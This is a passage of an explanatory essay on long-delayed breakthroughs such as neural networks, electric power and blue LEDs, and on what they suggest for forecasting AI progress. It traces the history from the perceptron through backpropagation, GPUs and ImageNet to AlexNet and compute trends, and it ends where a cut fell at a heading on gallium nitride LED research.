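# Long-delayed technology breakthroughs and what they imply for forecasting AI progress

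## Why forecasters of AI study technologies that arrived late

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells. During training, the strengths of the connections between the units change with each example, so nobody has to write the rules for the task by hand. Researchers began working on neural networks in the early 1950s, but for most of the next six decades the networks learned little of interest. In 2012 a neural network beat the standard computer vision methods at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of test photographs. That result changed the field of AI, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

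Neural networks are a long-delayed breakthrough, a technology that became dominant only decades after people showed that it could work. The other usual examples are LED lighting, solar power and vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins.

A forecast of AI progress gives a date or a probability for what AI systems will be able to do or how widely people will use them. The most disputed forecasts concern human-level AI, meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some forecasters extrapolate from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can count it and plot it over time. But there are no past cases of human-level AI to average, so forecasters also draw on cases from the history of other technologies.

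The borrowed cases form a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If a forecaster lists forty technologies that worked in a laboratory in 1960, and ten of them dominated their markets by 2000, the forty are the reference class and the base rate is 25 percent. The base rate depends heavily on who made the list and how. A list of famous successes gives a base rate near 100 percent, an error known as survivorship bias.

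### How long a delay lasts

A technology that arrives late goes through four stages. The demonstration is the first time somebody shows the technology working. Dormancy is the years that follow, when little seems to happen. Takeoff is the point at which performance, sales or research attention begins to rise fast and keeps rising. Dominance begins when the technology becomes the usual choice for its purpose. For most technologies, people can reasonably disagree by decades about when each stage began.

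How late neural networks arrived depends on the starting date chosen. In an essay of August 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the first computational model of a neuron to 1943 and the type of unit still recognizable in today's networks to 1960. His IEEE Spectrum column *The Other Side of the Innovator's Dilemma* (2022) includes two later candidates. In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima published a network that learned to classify handwritten digits wherever they appeared in an image. In 1989, Yann LeCun combined Fukushima's ideas with backpropagation, a training method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error on examples with known answers.

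| Starting point | Year | Years until the 2012 ImageNet result |
|---|---|---|
| First computational model of a neuron | 1943 | 69 |
| Modern form of the artificial neuron | 1960 | 52 |
| Fukushima's digit-reading network | 1979 | 33 |
| LeCun's network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 |

The longest estimate of the delay is three times the shortest. The 1943 model was theoretical, so it hardly counts as a demonstration. A reasonable date for the first demonstration is 1979 if the task is image recognition, where neural networks had their breakthrough in 2012, or the 1950s if any machine that learns counts. Brooks also estimates that researchers usually need ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to show a new idea working solidly in a laboratory, so even what counts as the "first demonstration" is open to argument.

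The end date is just as imprecise, because it depends on the measure. Electricity in the United States is a useful check because the statistics are good. Thomas Edison opened generating stations in London and New York in 1882. In *Electricity's Slow Rollout* (2022), another IEEE Spectrum column, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil describes what followed. National output rose from 6 terawatt-hours in 1902 to 25 in 1912, so by that measure takeoff came within about thirty years. But fewer than 5 percent of households had access in 1900, and the largest increase, from roughly 35 to 68 percent, came in the 1920s. Access reached 98.8 percent in 1956, seventy-four years after the first stations opened.

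Even a wired house might use little power. About two thirds of homes had a connection in 1930, but homes used less than a tenth of the country's electricity that year, and their share reached a quarter only in the late 1960s. Factories took most of the early output as they replaced steam engines with electric motors. Someone can therefore make the delay look short by citing factories or long by citing refrigerators.

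According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its low around 1999 and recovered fully by the early 2010s. By this measure, research interest in AI was growing again more than a decade before the ImageNet result, but the figures cover all of AI and may not be a good guide to interest in neural networks in particular.

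These stages matter for AI because forecasters often argue without noticing that they are predicting different ones. Someone who predicts that a laboratory will build human-level AI by a given year is predicting a demonstration, while someone who predicts that AI will do most of the economy's work is predicting dominance. Both could be right even if the two events happen decades apart.

### What people draw from late arrivals

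At a minimum, late breakthroughs show that long failure does not prove impossibility. Thirty years of poor results from neural networks turned out to be weak evidence about what they could do, because nobody had yet tried them under the conditions they needed. A bottleneck is a missing input, part or condition without which the rest of a technology is of little use. While a bottleneck remains, repeated failure mostly confirms that it is there. This is a good reply to the argument that human-level AI will never come because earlier promises of it failed. But it gives no reason to think that any particular stalled technology has a bottleneck that will clear. It also does not address philosophical arguments that machine intelligence is impossible in principle, since those never relied on the track record.

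The history of neural networks only partly supports the bolder inference that takeoff can be abrupt. In 2015, answering Edge's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Brooks judged the new learning algorithms spectacularly better than those of three years earlier, and people who expect sudden jumps in AI often point to this episode. But the history in Brooks's column is more gradual. During the 1990s researchers assembled MNIST, a standard database of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, which let them measure each improvement precisely. The networks made a lot of progress on digits but remained no match for established methods on the arbitrary images that early self-driving cars and industrial robots produced. More improvements followed in the 2000s. A method that improves steadily will still overtake its rival in one particular year, and that year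 looks like a break to anyone who watches only the winner. The change therefore seemed abrupt partly because of what people were looking at, though improvement after 2012 really was fast.

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly rely on different historical evidence, that even a working technology takes decades to come into wide use. Inventors patented or introduced the electric stove in 1912 and the refrigerator in 1913, but by Smil's account these did not reach three quarters of American households until the 1940s. Radio, the fastest to spread of the appliances Smil considers, reached that share in 1937. Smil argues more generally that diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, households and the economy, follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing again. Household appliances are a debatable guide to software, which doesn't require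 new wiring in each home. Slow diffusion is also compatible with abrupt takeoff, because performance can improve suddenly in a laboratory while most firms carry on as before.

The last common inference is that a neglected rival may win, which is the subject of Brooks's column. He starts from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), a book by the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen that became popular with venture capitalists. Most readers remember Christensen's point that a well-run company cannot afford to switch to the approach that will eventually replace its business until it is too late. Makers of photographic film knew in the mid-1990s that digital cameras would replace film, but switching at almost any moment would have lost them money.

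Brooks is more interested in a point about the newcomers that readers tend to forget. Their product may be much worse for years, and some of them survive because they find a niche that the established firms cannot fill. Early digital cameras had far lower resolution than film, but they were small. Brooks carried one on a key chain and photographed the people at every meeting to help remember their faces. Niches like this let the makers keep improving the product until it was good enough for everyone else.

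Brooks then applies the pattern to research, comparing neural networks to the digital camera. Computer vision had entrenched methods, but a few people kept working on neural networks, then the weaker alternative, until neural networks overtook those methods. Brooks warns that small groups are now working on methods the field's current leaders have not begun to consider, and that one of those groups will someday surprise everyone.

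The column discusses only these two cases and leaves out LED lighting, solar power and mRNA vaccines. The parallel between the two is loose. Buyers paid for bad digital cameras because the cameras did something film could not. Researchers could test early neural networks on handwritten digits and measure the results, but Brooks describes no customers who sustained the work. Brooks also doesn't count the small groups that worked for decades without success, so forecasters can't use the column to estimate how likely any given outsider is to succeed.

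Neural networks were neglected only some of the time. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, Brooks sums up the column as the story of a small band of true believers who worked in obscurity. That fits Geoffrey Hinton, who spent three decades at the University of Toronto working in what The New Yorker's profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* calls an "unglamorous subfield." But in March 1988 Brooks had described neural networks as the new fashion, the boom that followed the bust in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he remarked that they had already been the next big thing three times. Neural networks would have looked popular and overhyped to an observer in 1988 and tired to one ten years later, and neither impression would have helped much in predicting the breakthrough of 2012.

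Brooks's own forecasts show that this inference gives little idea of which outsider will win, or when, even to a forecaster who firmly believes that one will. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing after deep learning, the many-layered kind of neural network that won in 2012, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026) he considered the narrower question of what might replace the 1960-style artificial neuron, and expected several candidates but no clear winner by 2036.

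### Why the same history supports opposite forecasts

People who know these cases do not tend to agree about AI, which suggests that the cases do not support a single conclusion. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that disputes over AI's future rest less on technical facts than on differing beliefs about how technology develops over the long run. They ask only why people disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society at all, and set aside whether it would be good or bad.

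People in one camp, called "transformationalists", think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, probably soon. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable. The most ambitious of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider profound change likely if present trends continue and intelligence beyond the human level is feasible.

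The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but think the transformationalists have the wrong curve. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range predictions about technology. Fisher and Severini place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to the strong skeptics because he limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Three questions divide the camps. The first is whether intelligence outside biology is possible, and whether people could recognize it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and from how much of the past. The third, on which late arrivals bear most directly, is whether technological progress as a whole will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini describe it as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations,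 and grows steadily if the two keep pace. If innovations pull ahead, each one makes the next easier, leading to the runaway acceleration that Kurzweil and others call the Singularity.

Late arrivals fit either end of this scheme. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that acceleration continues because a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, with each curve steeper than the last. A dormant technology that takes off just as its rival levels off fits this theory. A skeptic can point to how long each bottleneck in the same history took to clear, and to an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited by Fisher and Severini, that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years. On that view, the next bottleneck will take more research to clear than the last. Brooks, for example, celebrates the outsiders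 who surprised everyone in 2012, but by his own account he is usually the outlier in surveys of experts, with a date for human-level AI ten or twenty times further off than that of the next most pessimistic person.

Fisher and Severini conclude that such questions may never be fully answerable and that the heavier burden of argument falls on the transformationalists, who need a favorable answer to all three. That burden is fair for anyone who claims certainty, but Fisher and Severini go too far in treating these as questions that evidence cannot help answer, as one of their own examples shows. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 percent. Use in the United States is now around 92 percent and still rising. Modis had offered the figure as notional, but it was specific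 enough to be proved wrong. An S-curve suits internet use, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but he still misjudged the ceiling because early data give little indication of where a curve will level off.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Fisher and Severini stress that believing advanced AI is inevitable pushes companies and governments to race for it, which makes its arrival more likely. By contrast, when AI fell out of fashion after the 1980s, Communications of the ACM recounts, grants became harder to get and there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Low expectations may therefore have lengthened the delay that later forecasters use as data.

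## Neural networks: decades short of computing power and data

Neural networks fell out of favor twice before 2012, once after 1969 and again in the 1990s. Low expectations deepened both slumps, but the networks also had shortcomings. During the first slump, AI researchers had no practical way to train a network with more than one layer. By the second slump, they had a training method, but not the computing power or the labeled examples to make it work on anything much harder than handwriting.

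### The perceptron and its critics

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modeled a neuron as a logical unit. The unit adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold, or 0 otherwise. Networks of these units can compute any expression in elementary logic, but a person had to choose the connections because the model included no way to learn them.

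The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds the results. When it gives a wrong answer in training, a simple rule adjusts the weights to bring its output closer to the correct answer. Rosenblatt's hardware version, the Mark I Perceptron, had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could not do some very easy tasks.

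The best-known example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which should output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and the unit fires when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights can prevent this.

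Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A second layer easily solves the XOR problem. One middle unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert still judged that extending the perceptron would be sterile. Their judgment had some basis at the time, because nobody in the field had a good way to tell which middle weights had caused a wrong answer.

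*The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, blames the book for a long pause in neural network research and a cut in its funding, which Rosenblatt's death in 1971 made worse. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes this standard account. He argues that people came to read the book as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI, a rival approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was establishing itself and its hold on research money. Among specialists, the meaning of the proofs stayed open to interpretation. Papert later wrote, in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that the usual history gives him a role in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances". If Olazaran is right, funding politics caused some of the delay after 1969. The training problem was still real, though more money might have solved it sooner.

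### Backpropagation and the bank checks

Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the network's error. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then calculates a gradient for each weight in the last layer, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Using the chain rule, a standard formula for the derivative of one function inside another, it works backward from those gradients to calculate the gradients for each earlier layer. The computer then adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with another example.

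Backpropagation finds all the gradients with roughly as much computation as a few runs of the network. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network to see what happens, which would take 60,000 runs per step for a network with 60,000 weights.

Several people discovered backpropagation. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea to the control theory of the early 1960s, when few people saw its use for machine learning. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, 2012) cites work by Paul Werbos from 1974, Seppo Linnainmaa from 1976, and LeCun and a group including Hinton from 1985. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular. For about twenty-five years, then, progress was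 slow partly because the people who needed the method did not know that a version of it existed.

Researchers' worry that training would get stuck at a local minimum also contributed to the delay. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist. LeCun and colleagues report that local minima turned out not to be a major problem in practice. They could not fully explain why, so researchers could settle the question only by training networks.

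LeCun's own networks were convolutional. Each unit in the early layers receives input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share weights, so the network can learn a single detector, such as one for vertical edges, and apply it across the whole image. LeNet-5, the network in the 1998 paper, has about 345,000 connections but only 60,000 separate weights to learn.

Fewer weights meant that the network needed fewer examples. LeCun and colleagues give an approximate rule for the gap between a network's error on new images and its error on the images it trained on:

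gap ≈ *k*(*h*/*P*)^*α*

Here *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the network's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), *k* is a constant, and *α* lies between 0.5 and 1. A network with more capacity needs more examples to keep the gap from growing, so computing power alone would not have been enough.

After training on 60,000 handwritten digits for two to three days on a single processor, LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent of test digits. According to the 1998 paper on LeNet-5, training a network that size in 1989 would have taken several weeks and required more data than was available, so nobody considered it. The 1989 version had about 2,600 weights.

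The technology found a commercial niche, much as the early digital camera did. NCR built LeNet-5 into check-reading machines for banks. The 1998 paper gives the volume as several million checks a day in one passage and millions a month in another. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States. But the technology did not have the same success with larger and more complex images, and its niche never widened as the camera's had.

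### Why researchers turned to support vector machines

Neural networks also had a strong competitor. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. LeCun and colleagues compared the methods on the same digits:

| Method | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Three smaller LeNets combined | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5, with artificially distorted extra examples | 0.8% |
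| Best SVM | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| Ordinary SVM | 1.1–1.4% |

The best SVM nearly matched the networks without any built-in knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications to read a digit, far more than LeNet-5, but a streamlined version needed only about 60 percent more than the network. Given these figures, choosing SVMs was reasonable. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues could only predict that the networks' advantage in speed and memory would grow as databases grew.

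Attempts to train networks with many layers had also gone badly. Krizhevsky and his coauthors recall that many researchers wrongly concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too hard. *Technology changes fast*, an essay on a programmer's newsletter, describes a December 2006 article that joked that a leading expert on neural networks had a wide choice of careers, from professor at one university to professor at another. Around 2012, a leading computer vision conference still rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

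### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. For a batch of examples, this amounts to multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. The product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has a million entries, each the sum of 1,000 products. No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once.

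The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer in the 2000s had one or a few cores. Much of the chip's area went to fast memory and control circuits, which help when each step of a program depends on the one before but do little for a million independent sums. A graphics processing unit (GPU) must apply the same few operations to huge numbers of pixels many times a second, so its designers used its transistors for a large number of simple arithmetic units.

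The first researchers to exploit this had to express their calculation as a drawing task. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored the two matrices as textures, the images that graphics programs paste onto surfaces. They then had the chip draw a rectangle covering the whole screen, so that the "color" of each pixel was one entry of the answer. Their network, which detected text in images, ran about 20 times as fast as on a CPU. Preparing the textures took nearly nine tenths of the GPU's time, so the speedup for the arithmetic alone was even larger. The speedup applied only to running an already trained network.

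In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers run calculations on its GPUs without presenting them as graphics tasks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific work such as weather simulation in mind, not neural networks. Few customers wanted CUDA at first, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent. Video games had created the market for GPUs, and those sales funded much of the hardware that neural networks had lacked.

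Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train neural networks on a GPU. The main obstacle was copying data to the GPU. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, only 0.5 percent of the time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest on moving numbers in and out. So they kept all the weights on the GPU and sent over the training examples in large blocks. Their largest densely connected network had 45 million weights and took 29 minutes to process a million examples, compared with more than a day on a dual-core CPU.

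That is the source of the often-cited 72.6-fold speed-up, which was the best case. The smallest network in the same test ran 12.9 times as fast on the GPU, and networks whose units each received input from only a patch of the image ran about 10 times as fast. The GPU helped most with large, densely connected networks, which researchers had rarely been able to try. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has since used the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of luck, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines.

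Jeffrey Dean, who later led research at Google, tried to get more computing power as an undergraduate in 1990 by training a neural network on 64 processors at once. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) estimates that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of that period. He credits Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, with making such computers available from about 2008. But that rate gives only a 500-fold gain between 1990 and 2008. GPUs, larger groups of processors and longer training runs must account for much of the difference, and the million-fold estimate is itself rough.

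### How Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet

The missing data came from Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks. As a doctoral student, she had built a collection of 9,000 labeled images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. When she moved to Princeton in 2007, she set out to build one that covered nearly every kind of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 things that could be photographed.

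Li planned to find candidate pictures through Google's image search and pay students to check them. She and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final collection. So the data, too, depended on services that other companies had built for other purposes, and LeCun could not have afforded the same labor in 1995.

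The conference that accepted Li's paper in 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk. To attract interest, she started an annual contest using a smaller set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement the second year. Understanding AI recounts that Li began to wonder whether the collection was too much for most algorithms.

### What AlexNet did in 2012

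The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in 2012, which others named AlexNet, has eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, and in the last three every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million weights, too many to train on one GPU with 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split it across two gaming cards that exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

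The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto team's error was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. The Toronto team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which it had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the comparison is fair. A single Toronto network had an error of 18.2 percent, which would still have won by eight points.

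The hardware was cheap. In the same year, a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). The two projects had different aims, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a university group with a small budget could have afforded only the cheaper one.

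People close to these events stress different shortages. In an epilogue written years later, the AlexNet team call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", while Dean emphasizes computing power. The contests of 2010 and 2011 suggest data alone was not enough, since the entrants had the same images and made little progress with older methods. GPUs alone were not enough either. Hinton's group was already training speech networks on them in 2009, but vision researchers had no labeled collection of this size until ImageNet came out that year.

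### How much was scale and how much was new ideas

AlexNet is a close relative of LeNet-5, so comparing them gives some idea of what had changed in fourteen years.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 7 | 8 |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Input image | 32 × 32 pixels, gray | 224 × 224 pixels, color |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
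| Hardware | One 200 MHz processor | Two GPUs |
| Training time | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |

AlexNet's layout was close to LeNet-5's, and training took only about twice as long, but it used something like 200,000 times as much compute. From the published layer sizes, AlexNet needs roughly 700 million multiplications to process an image once, compared with about 345,000 for LeNet-5, and it processed about 90 times as many images in training.

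However, AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5 but only twenty times as many training images, so the gap between training error and test error grew, as the 1998 rule predicted. Without countermeasures, the network overfitted, memorizing its training images instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones.

The team used two main methods to reduce overfitting. They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which Hinton's group had just introduced. For every training example, the computer switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half. No unit can then depend on another particular unit, so each has to learn something useful by itself. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

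A change to the network's units also made training faster. Older networks passed each unit's total through a curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large values. Where the curve is flat, the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly change. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the slope is the same for all positive totals. In a test on a small four-layer network, ReLUs reached the same training error six times as fast as tanh units. If the same factor held for AlexNet, its six days of training would have taken more than a month with tanh units. Krizhevsky and his coauthors write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

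Smaller adjustments helped less. Letting neighboring units dampen one another cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and using overlapping regions in the pooling layers cut it by 0.3 points.

More computing power and data therefore account for most of the breakthrough, but new methods also contributed. The ReLU didn't require a modern chip, and someone could have tried it on LeNet-5. It would have saved days of training, but researchers would still have lacked a million labeled photographs. A team in 2012 with the GPUs and the photographs but only the methods of 1998 would have faced slow training and severe overfitting, and would probably have had to wait a few more years for better hardware or invent the same methods.

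### How training compute grew after the breakthrough

Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed. Money then sped up the growth in computing. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute used to train more than 100 milestone systems from 1952 to early 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterward.

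Training compute grows about 50-fold in a decade if it doubles every 21.3 months, the central estimate for the early period, and about two million-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, the later estimate. The early rate roughly matches Moore's law, which suggests that compute grew mostly because hardware improved. The later rate is far too fast for better hardware alone to explain, so developers must also have been using more chips and spending more per model.

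The acceleration is not in much doubt, but estimates of its exact rate rely on a small sample. Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues find no clear jump that marks the start of the new era, though their results barely change whether they put it in 2010 or 2012. They identify a separate group of very large models, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, in which compute doubled about every ten months, but they are not confident that the group is distinct. An earlier analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Computing was also both a cause and an effect of progress, because cheap computing made AlexNet possible and AlexNet's success then persuaded companies to pay for more.

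Language models grew out of the same combination of large networks, large datasets and parallel chips. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that can process all the words of a training passage in parallel and so makes good use of GPUs. A model that learns to predict the next word can train on ordinary text, which already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it as Li's workers labeled photographs. Developers made these models steadily larger, encouraged by scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls regularly as data, model size and training compute increase. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent passages in 2020, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in late 2022.

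As of December 2026, the leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. The leading systems are still neural networks trained with backpropagation.

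## LED lighting: thirty years without a bright blue light

A missing material held back the light-emitting diode (LED). Factories in several countries were making red and green LEDs by the late 1960s, but household lamps need white light, which requires blue, and nobody sold a bright blue LED until 1993. No other industry needed good crystals of gallium nitride, the material that made blue LEDs possible, so the few people who wanted them had to learn to grow them. Neural networks, by contrast, eventually got their chips from the video game industry. After the bright blue LED went on sale, LEDs took another two decades or so to become the usual household lamp.

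### How an LED makes light

An LED is a small semiconductor crystal with two main layers. The n-type layer has spare electrons, and the p-type layer has "holes", which are empty places that electrons can drop into. Manufacturers create the layers by doping the crystal, or adding a little of another element.

A battery connected the right way round drives electrons and holes together at the boundary between the layers, called the p-n junction. An electron that drops into a hole gives up energy, which can leave the crystal as a photon, a particle of light. The photon's energy is roughly equal to the material's band gap, the difference in energy between a free electron and one that has filled a hole. Photons with more energy have shorter wavelengths, so the band gap fixes the color:

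wavelength in nanometers ≈ 1,240 / band gap in electron volts

| Material | Band gap (electron volts) | Wavelength (nanometers) | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium arsenide | 1.4 | 890 | Infrared |
| Gallium phosphide | 2.2 | 560 | Yellow-green |
| Needed for blue | about 2.6 | 480 | Blue |
| Gallium nitride | 3.4 | 365 | Ultraviolet |

The figure for blue comes from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Release of the world's first commercial indium-gallium-nitride / gallium-nitride blue LED*. Pure gallium nitride has too wide a band gap for blue and emits ultraviolet light, so engineers add indium to narrow the gap.

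Some crystals with a wide enough band gap still emit light poorly because the gap is indirect, which means that an electron can emit light only with help from a vibration of the crystal. This happens rarely, so most of the energy turns into heat. Silicon carbide has a wide, indirect gap, and its blue LEDs were always inefficient.

### Red LEDs and the indicator lamp

Silicon carbide was the first crystal in which anyone saw light produced by an applied voltage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, traces the history to H. J. Round of the Marconi company, who put a voltage across a crystal in 1907 and saw yellow light. The Soviet physicist Oleg Losev published several articles on the glow in the 1920s and 1930s. Neither man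 had a modern theory of electrons in solids to work from, and nobody explained the glow in terms of a p-n junction until 1951.

In 1962 Nick Holonyak and a colleague at General Electric reported red light from a mixture of gallium arsenide and gallium phosphide. Adding phosphorus widens the band gap enough to make the light visible, and the gap stays direct as long as phosphorus replaces less than about 45 percent of the arsenic. Bright blue light came 86 years after Round's report and 31 years after Holonyak's. Holonyak's is the fairer starting point, because before the 1950s nobody knew enough to design an LED.

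Red and green LEDs were too dim to light a room but bright enough for indicator lamps. Manufacturers sold them for electronic equipment and telephones, and then for the digits in calculators and watches. These uses gave LEDs an early market, as reading bank checks did for neural networks, and the LED market lasted longer. Sales paid for factories and for experience with related crystals, though the tools that finally worked on gallium nitride owed at least as much to research on lasers, including those in compact disc players.

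### Why white light needed blue

A white LED lamp needs a source at the blue end of the spectrum, whether it mixes colors or uses a phosphor. Mixing requires blue because the eye sees white when red, green and blue light arrive together. A phosphor is a material that absorbs light of one color and gives off another. An ordinary phosphor can turn blue light into yellow or red, whose photons carry less energy, but it cannot turn red light into blue.

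Lécuyer and Ueyama recount in *The Logics of Materials Innovation* (2013) that RCA, the American electronics company, began growing gallium nitride in 1968 because it wanted to make a flat television screen from LEDs and had no blue one. Researchers generally expected blue LEDs to open up the lighting market too, so lack of demand does not explain the delay.

### Why gallium nitride was so hard to use

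Philips considered gallium nitride for lighting in the late 1950s, but its researchers could make only a powder of tiny crystals and turned to gallium phosphide. Herbert Maruska at RCA spent more than eight months on the problem. He too got white powder at around 600°C, but in November 1968 he raised the temperature to 900°C and grew the first single-crystal film of gallium nitride, on a sapphire base.

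Sapphire was the best available base for growing gallium nitride, but it was still a poor one. In his Nobel lecture, *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, Shuji Nakamura (2014) puts the mismatch between the two crystals at about 16 percent. Because their atoms don't line up, the growing film fills with dislocations, lines along which the crystal's regular pattern breaks. Gallium nitride on sapphire had about a billion of them per square centimeter.

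The other obstacle was the p-type layer. Gallium nitride comes out of the reactor n-type, and Maruska tried to make it p-type by doping it with zinc, magnesium, cadmium and mercury, but all four failed. RCA's Jacques Pankove then designed an LED that used an insulating layer instead of a p-type one, and in 1971 his colleague Edward Miller built it. It worked but was far too dim to sell.

RCA ended the project in 1974. Lécuyer and Ueyama connect the decision to the technical failures and to Japanese competition in televisions, while an account in Physics Today cites budget cuts after RCA withdrew from the computer market. Bell Labs, Philips, Hitachi and Toshiba dropped gallium nitride around the same time.

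The researchers who gave up knew what the main obstacles were. In a 1973 review, Pankove listed two major goals for the field: single crystals free of strain and a dopant that would make the material strongly p-type. Researchers reached both within sixteen years. Pankove had identified the obstacles correctly, but his list didn't indicate how long they would take to overcome, or whether anyone would overcome them.

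### What Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura each solved

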